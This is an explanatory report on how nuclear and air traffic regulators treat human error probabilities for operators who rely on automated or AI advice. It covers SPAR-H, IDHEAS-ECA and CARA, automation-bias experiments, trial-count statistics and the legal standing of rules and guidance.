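# What regulators require of human performance when operators rely on automated or AI advice

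## What it means to put a number on human performance

Nuclear operators, pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians increasingly work with software that offers a diagnosis, an alert or a recommended action and leaves the decision to them. Safety then depends on both the software and the person, who has to notice when the advice is wrong. Engineers routinely estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails. Regulators disagree about whether anyone should have to make a similar estimate for the person, and some decline to make one.

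Suppose several alarms go off at once in a nuclear control room, and a diagnostic model that reads the plant's sensors displays a diagnosis of a leak in one cooling line. The operator has twenty minutes before the situation becomes hard to recover, and isolating the line takes eight, which leaves twelve minutes to spare. The operator can use that time to compare the diagnosis with the raw readings or ask a colleague, or can trust the diagnosis and act at once. Acting at once is best if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the operator shuts off a healthy line while the real leak continues.

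Tools like this are under development. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that AI diagnostic models already perform well, but that researchers have said little about how to present the results to operators.

### The vocabulary

The chance that this operator accepts a wrong diagnosis is a human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines probability by that ratio in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). An HEP covers failing to take the right action as well as taking a wrong one. It belongs to a defined task, so a rate of one error in a thousand means little unless the operators, the task, the displays and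 the time available are specified.

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the set of methods for identifying the human failures that matter to safety and estimating their probabilities. Under the NRC definition, analysts can base these estimates on data, models or expert judgement, so a human error probability (HEP) in a safety document does not necessarily rest on a count of actual errors. The estimates feed into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate the frequency of an accident. An HEP has no unit of time, so to get the number of errors expected per year, the analyst must multiply it by how many times a year the situation arises.

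A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as time pressure or a poor display, that raises or lowers an HEP. The NRC's SPAR-H method shows how analysts use these factors. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, list eight: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst starts from a nominal HEP and multiplies it by a number for each factor that really drives performance in the case at hand. The nominal value is 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. For diagnosis it is 0.01, according to *SPAR-H*, a page of an informal wiki on AI in nuclear operations. A task that involves both gets roughly the sum, 0.011. Procedures that quickly lead a crew through an otherwise difficult diagnosis cut the diagnosis figure by a factor of ten. Bad conditions push it up,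 and enough of them together would push it past 1, so the method has a correction:

HEP = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

Here N is the nominal value and F is the product of all the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and F = 200, plain multiplication gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. The corrected figure is 0.67.

None of the eight factors is specific to AI advice. The nearest fit is probably the worst level of the ergonomics factor, "missing/misleading", which covers instruments that give inaccurate readings. But a faulty diagnostic model presents a finished conclusion, which may well be harder to doubt than a wrong number on a gauge. *PSA Integration*, another page of the same wiki, notes that there are no empirical values for AI-related factors, and suggests using pessimistic ones to check whether the AI still brings a net benefit. Experiments point to some candidates for such factors.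 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

Credit is the reduction in risk claimed in a safety case on the expectation that a person will act correctly. The term is common in regulation. For example, the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) concerns the "crediting" of operator actions in place of automatic ones.

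Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the operator isolates the healthy line. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a second leak goes unnoticed because the model reported only one. In HRA, however, omission means failing to perform a required task, and commission means performing it wrongly or doing something extra and harmful. An operator who follows bad advice to leave a pump off has therefore committed an error of commission in the automation bias sense and an error of omission in the HRA sense.

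### Two error rates, multiplied

Suppose the software's diagnosis is wrong once in 100 uses, and the operator misses one wrong diagnosis in 10. Over 10,000 uses, the software is wrong 100 times. The operator catches 90 of those errors and misses 10, so harmful advice gets through once in 1,000 uses, compared with once in 100 without the operator. The credit for the operator is therefore a factor of ten, and it depends entirely on the operator's miss rate.

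A developer can estimate the first figure by running the software on cases with known answers. The second figure, which regulators treat so differently, is the probability that the person errs given that the advice is wrong. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the second is conditional in this way.

Multiplying an operator's error rate when working alone by the software's error rate doesn't show how often both will be wrong together. If each misdiagnoses one event in 100, the multiplication gives one joint error in 10,000, but this assumes that the two are independent. They aren't, because they draw on the same plant data and the operator has already seen the software's answer. HRA analysts call this problem dependence. Whaley and colleagues trace it to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next, and they list misleading feedback among its causes.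 They also warn about a second checker who stands at the operator's shoulder, knows and trusts the operator, and checks without a form. An operator reviewing a usually reliable AI is in a rather similar position. *PSA Integration* places the dependence between person and AI somewhere between zero and complete, and adds that existing HRA models handle such intermediate dependence poorly.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows most clearly how heavily a person's accuracy can depend on whether the advice is right. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion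 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. If the control-room operator missed wrong advice as often as the very experienced radiologists did, 54.5% of the time, harmful advice would get through about once in 180 uses instead of once in 1,000. The system was simulated and the task was different, so nobody should copy 54.5% into a nuclear risk model, but anyone who assumes that the operator will miss harmful advice only one time in 10 has to justify that figure.

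Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern for patients who might be deteriorating. More accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, their performance degraded by over 100%, even when the display also showed annotated patient data that contradicted the prediction. An average over all cases would hide this difference. The researchers want developers to test people and AI together, on good, mediocre and poor advice.

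Testers therefore have to measure the second figure on cases where the advice is wrong, but published rates of automation bias often use some other denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate among wrong-advice cases must be higher. The 7% also leaves out experts who were wrong at first and stayed wrong. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. A human error probability (HEP) would not reflect that increase, because it is based on the number of misses, regardless of their size.

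In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials (143 cases in a sample of 1,592), and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. One would need to know how many of the trials included wrong advice before applying either figure to operators. The experiment measured errors of commission but could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act before the advice appeared.

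In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The simple arithmetic above leaves out this separate failure. *PSA Integration* covers every combination of right or wrong advice and an operator who follows or overrides it. If the operator overrides correct advice one time in 50, that makes 198 cases in 10,000 uses, compared with only 10 in which the operator accepts wrong advice. Many of the 198 may cause nothing worse than a delay. Some could be serious, and an HEP for "accepts a wrong diagnosis" would include none of them.

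The operator's miss rate can also rise as the software's error rate falls. If the developer improves the software until it is wrong once in 1,000 uses, and the operator still misses one wrong answer in 10, harmful advice gets through once in 10,000 uses. But an operator who almost never sees an error may stop checking. If the miss rate rises to one in two, harmful advice gets through once in 2,000 uses, and a tenfold improvement in the software has only halved the risk.

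### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a company tests its operators on wrong diagnoses and they catch every one. The true error probability could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of n error-free trials in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest error probability that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

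In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials and warn against concluding from a few unharmed patients that a treatment is harmless.

| Error-free trials | 95% upper limit on the error probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim of a 1% error rate therefore takes about 300 trials without an error, and a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000. With more than 30 or so error-free trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the error rate that can be claimed. If one error occurs, the 1% claim takes about 470 trials.

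To demonstrate even the modest "one in 10" from the control-room example, operators would have to catch all of 29 wrong diagnoses. If the software is wrong once in 100 uses, it would take around 2,900 uses in ordinary operation to produce that many errors. Testers will usually have to plant the errors instead, which can distort the results. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. People who see bad advice that often have good reason to become suspicious, so a test with many planted errors may make them look more vigilant than they would be at work.

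The formula also assumes that trials are independent and have the same error probability. Thirty scenarios run by one crew in a week are not independent, because the crew learns, tires and carries its habits from one to the next.

HRA estimates often go well below anything a test of this kind could confirm. Whaley and colleagues expect typical HEPs for actions after an accident has begun to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001. Confirming a value of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 error-free trials, which no simulator programme is likely to run, so such values rely on models and judgement. The same guidance suggests a floor of 0.00001 for any single HEP, because below that, events that the analysis normally ignores start to matter. For instance, a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour.

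### What "required" means

Whether a regulator "requires" a number depends on the kind of document the number appears in. Statutes rank highest, followed by the binding rules that agencies issue under them. A licence condition or an order is also binding, but only on the company it names. The NRC states in the front matter of its technical reports that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders.

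Endorsed standards come next. An engineering society writes the standard, and the regulator accepts it, often with changes, as one way of showing compliance. In American nuclear risk assessment, for example, a company can show that its PRA is acceptable by following an industry standard, as supplemented by the NRC staff's positions in a regulatory guide. The standard's "high-level requirements" and "supporting requirements" bind a company only if it has chosen to follow the standard, or if a rule or its licence makes the standard compulsory.

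Guidance describes what a regulator will accept. A company may propose an alternative, but it must then persuade the regulator, which can be slow and expensive, so in practice guidance can carry more force than its legal status suggests. European aviation has a formal category for such material, "acceptable means of compliance". Research reports and notices have even less legal standing. The NRC states that its Research Information Letters are not even guidance, and in an information notice from the 1990s it told plants that the notice's suggestions "are not NRC requirements". The SPAR-H instructions quoted earlier come from a laboratory report, so an analyst may legally use another method.

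At any of these ranks, a regulator can ask for different kinds of evidence about the operator in the control room. It can ask for a probability. It can accept a capped value, which limits the credit given for human action, or a banded value, chosen from a few coarse ranges. It can ask for a time margin, which is the time available minus the time people need, or for the result of a test with real users. It can examine the design process behind the displays, procedures and training. Or it can impose a duty of oversight, which requires a company to put a capable person in charge but may not specify how often that person has to be right.

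## Nuclear risk assessment: the regime that asks for human error probabilities

Nuclear regulators want human error probabilities because an operator is often one of the safeguards in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that each later safeguard fails.

Suppose a plant has a certain kind of leak once in 100 years, and the automatic system that should respond fails once in 1,000 demands. The operators then have to start the cooling by hand, and the frequency of core damage by this route is:

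0.01 per year × 0.001 × HEP

With a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01, that comes to once in 10 million years. A rough estimate of the HEP is better than leaving the operators out of the model. Leaving them out assumes either that they never fail, so this route adds nothing to the risk, or that they always fail, so it adds 100 times as much as it does with an HEP of 0.01.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how much operators can matter, because a model of equipment failures alone would have missed most of what turned a stuck valve into a partial meltdown. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. They then misjudged how much water was in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. Someone had also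 left two emergency feedwater valves closed, apparently after a test, and the crew took eight minutes to notice.

HEPs also let a company compare actions. If raising an HEP tenfold barely changes the total risk, its exact value hardly matters, but if the total doubles, the company knows to train for that action or automate it. Researchers dispute how accurate HEPs are, but this comparison needs little more than the right order of magnitude.

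### Which plants must have a risk assessment

The NRC's rules on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) require some companies to produce a PRA, but none of them mentions human error probabilities (HEPs). The guidance and the industry standard that describe an acceptable PRA call for HEPs.

The clearest requirements apply to companies with a combined licence to build and operate a reactor under Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, and are binding. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, *§ 52.79 Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires the application to describe the plant's PRA and its results. *§ 50.71 Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires the company to have a PRA by the time it first loads fuel, covering both damage to the core (level 1) and the release of radioactive material that could follow (level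 2). The company must upgrade the PRA every four years until the plant closes for good. The rules refer to "NRC-endorsed consensus standards" only to settle which faults and operating modes the PRA must cover. According to the NRC's guide on PRA acceptability, companies that want approval for a standard design, or a licence to manufacture reactors, must also describe a PRA.

The NRC licensed nearly all of today's operating reactors under the older Part 50, in which a company first obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence. *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information in Light-Water Power Reactor* (NRC, 2026) confirms that Part 50 requires no PRA for a construction permit. The operating plants have PRAs anyway. In 1988 the NRC asked the companies running them to search for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and most used a PRA to do so. Companies have since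 found that a good PRA can gain them regulatory flexibility. The NRC has drafted wording that would extend the Part 52 duties to Part 50 plants, but it is not in force.

Part 53, the newest framework, is looser. The NRC adopted it in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), which took effect on 29 April 2026. It is an optional alternative to the older routes and is open to any reactor technology. The eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* requires a company to carry out a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two, and to update the analysis at least every five years. The analysis must identify and assess events that could lead to a release, including human errors. A Part 53 applicant must therefore examine human error, but could do so without a full PRA and perhaps without a single HEP. The NRC's web page *Part 53*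 lists "flexible use of risk methodologies" first among the rule's major features.

### The guides and the standard

At the older plants, HEPs usually reach the regulator as part of a company's request. For example, the company may ask to test a pump less often and argue that the added risk is small. Regulatory Guide 1.174 (Revision 3, 2018) describes how the NRC judges such requests. It is guidance, and the company decides whether to rely on a PRA.

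The guide sets numerical thresholds for the whole plant but not for the operator. An increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below one in 10,000 per year, and it normally won't consider a larger increase. Staff also look at safety margins and backup systems, so they don't decide on the numbers alone.

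A second document, Regulatory Guide 1.200, concerns whether the PRA behind the number is good enough. It endorses, with clarifications, a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society, and calls for a peer review of the PRA against that standard.

In January 2026 the NRC still endorsed the 2009 edition, although the societies had replaced it in 2022 and again with ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). The 2022 revision abolished the most demanding of three "capability categories", on the grounds that a standard should set minimum requirements and that the middle category already treated the most important risks realistically. The 2024 edition expanded only two requirements, both on human reliability.

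Reactors that use a coolant other than ordinary water have their own PRA standard, published in 2021. The NRC endorsed it in a trial guide in 2022 and issued the guide's first revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), in August 2026. The revision is also for trial use, so the guide is still not final.

### What the analyst has to do

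In the endorsed 2009 edition, the requirements for human reliability analysis (HRA) fall into nine groups. Analysts begin with errors made before anything has gone wrong. They review the plant's testing, maintenance and calibration routines for mistakes that would make equipment unable to work when needed, like leaving the feedwater valves closed at Three Mile Island. A mistake that could disable several backups at once deserves particular attention, as when one technician miscalibrates every sensor of the same type. Analysts can drop a mistake from the model if something would reliably reveal or undo it, such as a functional test after maintenance.

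For the period after the initial fault, analysts work through the emergency procedures and talk to operators and trainers to establish what the crew has to do, what would prompt them to do it and how much time they have. Each way the crew could fail becomes an event in the model. The search starts from actions that the procedures call for, so it can easily miss harmful actions that no procedure mentions, such as isolating a healthy cooling line on bad advice. The NRC's 2005 good practices for HRA (NUREG-1792) encourage analysts to look for these actions too.

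Estimating every HEP carefully would take too long, so analysts can start with screening values, which are deliberately high. If an event hardly affects the result even at a screening value, it can keep that value. Guidance on fires from the NRC and the industry's research institute adds an intermediate "scoping" approach between a screening value and a detailed estimate. (For manual actions during a fire, the NRC also has a separate test based on time margins.)

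To reach the middle category, a PRA needs detailed estimates for significant events. An event is significant if it is involved in more than 0.5% of the calculated accident frequency, or if that frequency would more than double if the error were certain to happen. A detailed estimate must cover both diagnosing the problem and carrying out the response. It must also reflect conditions at the plant, including training, procedures, the clarity of the cues, the human-machine interface, and the time available and needed. HR-G3, which lists these conditions, is one of the two requirements that the 2024 edition expanded.

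Analysts must then look for dependence between errors in the same accident. Most use the five levels of dependence in a handbook that the NRC published in 1983. If the second error has probability p on its own, its probability after the first error rises as follows. The figures assume that each error has a probability of 0.01 on its own.

| Dependence | Formula | Second error, given the first | Both errors |
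|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice of dependence level can change the joint probability of two errors by a factor of 100. A diagnostic AI could create strong dependence between actions that look separate in the model. A crew that believes a wrong diagnosis may fail to start one system and shut down another for the same reason. The analyst should therefore treat the second error as very likely once the first has occurred.

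Even with some dependence between errors, long chains of them can produce implausibly small probabilities. Three independent errors at 0.01 each give one in a million, and four give one in 100 million. NUREG-1792 suggests that the joint probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not go below about 0.00001 without a justification. This is guidance, but NRC staff have asked companies applying for risk-informed changes to justify joint values below 0.00001 in fire models and below 0.000001 in models of other internal faults.

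Analysts may also claim credit for recovery, when someone corrects an error or restores failed equipment. Under requirement HR-H2 of the 2009 edition, both a procedure and operator training must cover the action (or the analyst must justify the absence of either), a cue must prompt it, and enough people must be available. HR-H2 is the other requirement that the 2024 edition expanded. The cue is important where people rely on AI advice, because a supervisor who looks at the same wrong diagnosis as the operator gets no new reason to doubt it.

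The analyst has to characterise the uncertainty in each HEP and give a mean value. If the median estimate is 0.01 but the true value could plausibly be ten times higher or lower, the commonly used lognormal distribution gives a mean of about 0.027, because the high values affect the average more than the low ones. The analyst also has to document the methods, inputs and assumptions well enough for a reviewer to follow.

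The standard requires an estimate but does not prescribe a method for making one. NRC researchers have compared a range of methods against the good practices in NUREG-1792, which closely parallel ASME's standard, and described each method's strengths and limits. Since 2022 the standard has also included requirements for judging whether a newly developed method is technically adequate, which a new method for operators with AI advice would have to meet.

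### One estimate, worked

SPAR-H, whose eight performance shaping factors are described in the previous section, was designed to be quick to use. The NRC's own risk analysts use its step-by-step guide to assess events at plants.

In the example of the leak, the operators have to realise that the automatic system has failed. The nominal HEP for a diagnosis is 0.01. Suppose they have barely enough time, which multiplies it by 10, are under high stress, which multiplies it by 2, and face a moderately complex situation, which multiplies it by 2 again. The product of the multipliers is 40, so simple multiplication gives 0.4. The method's correction applies whenever three or more factors are adverse, as they are here:

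HEP = (0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

With this HEP, the frequency of core damage by this route is about once in 350,000 years, compared with once in 10 million years with the nominal value. If a change at the plant had caused that deterioration, the increase in core damage frequency would be too large to count as "very small" under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

Misleading AI advice could be rated under the ergonomics factor, which covers the human-machine interface. The factor's worst rating, for missing or misleading instruments, multiplies the HEP for diagnosis by 50, which on its own raises it from 0.01 to 0.5. Combined with the three conditions above, this rating gives an HEP of 0.95.

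At this end of the scale, the correction can lower the estimated HEP when another adverse factor is added. Misleading instruments and high stress together multiply the HEP by 100, which makes failure certain. If the situation is also moderately complex, there are three adverse factors, so the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. A sensible analyst would notice this anomaly, but it shows that the multipliers are a convention for reaching a usable figure.

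It would also be a mistake to apply the factor of 50 to every use of the AI, because the advice is usually right. The analyst has to consider right and wrong advice separately. Suppose that good advice earns the interface the method's best rating, which halves the HEP to 0.005, and that the AI is wrong once in 100 uses:

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.01

That is the same HEP as without the AI. Half of the risk now comes from the one case in 100 where the advice is wrong, and an analyst who modelled only the good interface would report half the true figure. If the AI were wrong once in 1,000 uses, the total would fall to about 0.0055. The result depends heavily on the multiplier of 50, which nobody derived from people using AI. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced most of the SPAR-H multipliers to the 1983 handbook, which describes operators working with dials, switches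 and paper procedures.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a more detailed method that NRC staff have since developed. The method replaces SPAR-H's split between diagnosis and action with five kinds of failure: in detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. Three factors, including the availability and reliability of information, set a base probability for each kind of failure, and others modify it. The method adds the modifiers' effects instead of multiplying them, so weights of 10, 2 and 2 would raise the base probability by a factor of 12 (1 + 9 + 1 + 1), not 40. It separately calculates the chance that the crew runs out of time. The NRC has commissioned a review of the technical basis for these rules. For AI advice, the main gain is that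 the analyst can identify more precisely where the failure lies. If an operator believes a wrong diagnosis, the error is a failure of understanding caused by unreliable information, which describes the problem better than "ergonomics" does. But none of the method's 20 factors was designed for AI advice, so the analyst still has to decide whether a wrong diagnosis stated confidently resembles the unreliable information in the older evidence.

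### Britain's broader expectation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, sets out its expectations in its Safety Assessment Principles. Under one of these, EHF.10, human reliability analysis (HRA) should cover every human action and administrative control on which safety depends. In its human reliability guide for inspectors applying this principle, ONR adds that the depth of the analysis should be proportionate. It also links HRA to employers' legal duty to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of risks, which in ONR's view must consider the impact of human error and the risk that people depart from their procedures and training.

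These expectations are broader than the American ones but not firmer about numbers. EHF.10 applies to old and new plants and to human actions that no PRA includes, whereas the PRA duty in American regulations depends on the type of licence. ONR also expects a reactor's safety case to include a PRA, which involves estimating HEPs. But the principles are guidance for inspectors, and EHF.10 uses the word "should". An analysis without a probability may be enough for an action that matters little to the overall risk.

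ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, shows how much room this leaves for judgement. ONR's human factors inspector found shortfalls against the regulator's expectations, but judged that many could wait until the detailed design. The inspector accepted that waiting increased the risk that design choices would be hard to reverse by then. ONR approved the design in 2022.

EHF.10 applies to operators who act on AI advice as it does to any other operator. If the safety case relies on the operator to catch a wrong diagnosis, catching it is a human action necessary for safety, and the company should analyse it.

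### What the NRC has said about AI and automation

The NRC's recent work on operators and advanced automation has concentrated on human factors engineering, the design of displays, tasks and training around people's abilities. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both human factors psychologists at the NRC, describe this work in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. They expect operators of advanced reactors to spend less time on manual control and more on monitoring, diagnosis and exceptions. They warn that operators who rarely intervene can lose both awareness and skill, and that both too much and too little trust in automation cause errors. But they don't estimate the probability of any of these problems.

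The research they list includes two 2026 NRC reports, on remote and autonomous operation, and continuing work on how to divide tasks between people and machines. None of it aims to estimate HEPs for people who receive AI advice. In their account, a company shows that its operators can cope by running realistic simulator tests with crews, which are part of the NRC's human factors review.

Part 53 takes a similar approach. Morrow and Hughes Green note its binding requirement that plant design reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people support safety or emergency functions. Risk analysis helps to decide where reviewers should look. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), draft guidance for Part 53, lists the analyses under section 53.450 among the sources that may identify important human actions. NRC staff also anticipate reactors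 so automated that the safety case gives no credit for human action. An applicant with such a design would have little need for an HEP for actions to rescue the plant, but would still have to consider errors that could start an accident.

Another proposal could give HEPs more influence at existing plants. A company can already make some plant changes without NRC approval if they cause no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies use quantitative risk results to show that a change meets this test. If a company installed an AI adviser this way and its calculation gave credit for the operators, it would have to choose an HEP for people who rely on the advice, and the NRC might not see that choice until after the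 system was in use.

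## European air traffic management: numbers for controllers, and how firmly they are required

American nuclear guidance calls for human error probabilities (HEPs) because a plant's risk model includes its operators. In European air traffic management (ATM), which covers air traffic control and the organisation of airspace and traffic flows, regulators first set a limit on accidents. Safety specialists then concluded that they needed HEPs for controllers to show that a service met that limit.

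### A limit for the whole system

EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management (ATM) across Europe, set the limit in *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), usually called ESARR 4. ESARR 4 required providers of air traffic services to assess the risk of every change they made to their systems. The maximum tolerable probability of ATM directly contributing to an accident involving a commercial aircraft was 1.55 per 100 million flight hours, or one accident in about 65 million hours. A contribution counts as direct if the accident would not have happened without it.

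No provider could demonstrate such a rate by testing a new system, because the test would need about 190 million flight hours without an accident (3 divided by the target, as in the earlier calculation for error-free trials). The provider instead has to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the system's parts, which under ESARR 4 include people as well as procedures and equipment.

The figure applies to ATM as a whole, at national or European level, so a provider also has to divide it among individual hazards. ESARR 4 contains no method for doing this. Suppose a provider assumes 100 hazards and gives each an equal share, 1.55 in 10 billion flight hours. One of the hazards is a fault that makes the radar display show the wrong altitude for an aircraft, which happens once in 100,000 flight hours. If the controller misses it, the remaining defences (collision warnings in the cockpit,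 the pilots' own lookout, the sheer amount of empty sky) prevent an accident in all but one case in 1,000. The accident rate from this hazard is then:

0.00001 × HEP × 0.001

To keep this within the hazard's share, the human error probability (HEP) must be no higher than 0.0155, which means the controller can miss the wrong altitude about once in 65 times. Someone now has to find out whether controllers meet that limit.

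ESARR 4 doesn't explicitly demand error rates for controllers. That demand was an inference from the target, though a fairly natural one for a service that depends so heavily on people. ESARR 4 never uses the term "human error probability", and a note allows providers to combine quantitative arguments with qualitative ones, such as professional judgement. It gives a figure for only the worst of its five severity classes, accidents. EUROCONTROL left the other four until it had collected enough incident data.

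EUROCONTROL also published a method for the assessment, the Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM). The provider first identifies hazards and sets a maximum frequency for each. It then works out whether the planned combination of people, procedures and equipment can stay within those frequencies, and finally collects evidence that the finished system does. In 2001 EUROCONTROL still expected to extend SAM beyond the first stage and to cover people properly. SAM was never compulsory. *Assessment of the EATM ‘Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology’* (2009), by the Safety Regulation Commission (SRC), considers it as one means of complying with ESARR 4. The SRC also recognised methods from the Dutch and German air traffic providers.

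### Where the error data came from

EUROCONTROL researchers looked for controller error rates and found hardly any. Kirwan and Gibson (2007) explain in *CARA* that the industry had learned a good deal from incident reports about the kinds of error controllers make, but little about how often they make them. One reason is that controllers and pilots are very good at catching errors. If a pilot reads back the wrong altitude and the controller corrects it, there is no incident to report. Incident records therefore omit many errors and, just as importantly, the number of opportunities for error.

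Using figures from the nuclear industry was unattractive because a controller handling a stream of aircraft works very differently from a crew responding to a plant fault. Kirwan and Gibson describe three early attempts to get figures for air traffic management, using incident information from a control centre, recordings of errors in a real-time simulation, and structured expert judgement for a safety case.

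*Human error data collection* (Kirwan, Gibson and Hickling, 2008) analyses the communication errors that controllers and pilots made in the simulation. A simulation solves the counting problem because researchers can record every exchange, including errors that someone corrects a moment later. The resulting human error probabilities (HEPs) agreed with other known data on communication errors. The method that Kirwan and Gibson later developed gives an HEP of 0.002, or one in 500, for a verbal slip when issuing an instruction, with a range of 0.001 to 0.003.

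The agreement is encouraging, but communication is only one part of a controller's job, and probably the easiest to measure. An observer can compare what a controller said with what they should have said. It is much harder to count the times a controller could have noticed a developing conflict and didn't.

### How CARA produces an estimate

The method is called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, Gibson and Kirwan describe a version that EUROCONTROL was still reviewing and had not yet released for use. They adapted it from HEART, a general method from 1986 that had already been through validation exercises.

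The analyst first matches the controller's task to one of 13 generic task types, each with a base HEP. These are some of them:

| Generic task type | Base HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique, trusted sound and visual signal | 0.0004 | none given |
| Search the radar display or flight strips, with some confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002–0.02 |
| Respond to a visual change in the display | 0.13 | 0.05–0.3 |
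| Identify an unanticipated change in the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Identify a routine conflict | 0.01 | holding value |
| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | holding value |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Manage routine traffic | 0.003 | holding value |

A "holding value" is a figure that still needs supporting data. Four of the 13 types have holding values, and they are close to the core of a controller's job: spotting routine conflicts, solving them, planning aircraft into and out of a sector, and managing routine traffic. The data are better for slips and for noticing things on a screen.

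Where several studies were available, Gibson and Kirwan combined them with a geometric mean. If three studies found 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.01 and the ordinary mean is 0.037. The geometric mean suits data that range over several orders of magnitude, but a risk calculation needs the ordinary mean. An analyst who uses CARA's base values directly in a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine to cause a hazard) will therefore tend to understate the risk. The bounds are 95% confidence intervals for the geometric mean. They show the uncertainty in that mean, not how much controllers or situations vary.

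The wrong altitude in the earlier example is almost identical to CARA's example of an unanticipated change, in which a digital flight level changes because the aircraft has deviated or the data are corrupt. The base HEP of 0.3 is about 20 times the permitted 0.0155. Highlighting the changed figure on the screen lowers the HEP to 0.13, which is still too high. A dedicated alarm that controllers trust would lower it to 0.0004, well within the limit, but the alarm only works if some other part of the system can detect that the altitude is wrong.

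Suppose the provider has no way to do that and instead requires controllers to check altitudes actively. The base HEP for a search is 0.005, which meets the limit. The analyst now has to adjust for performance shaping factors. CARA has 22, under the name "error-producing conditions", most with a maximum effect, the number by which the condition would multiply the HEP at its worst. Since conditions are seldom at their worst, the analyst also chooses an "assessed proportion of affect" between 0.05 (a very weak effect) and 1 (the full effect). The formula is:

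HEP = base HEP × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

E is the maximum effect of each condition, and A is the proportion of that effect that the analyst judges to apply. In this example, the controller is somewhat short of time, the display gives poor feedback, and long quiet periods reduce vigilance.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Assessed proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.2 | 3 |
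| Poor feedback from the display | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Low vigilance | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

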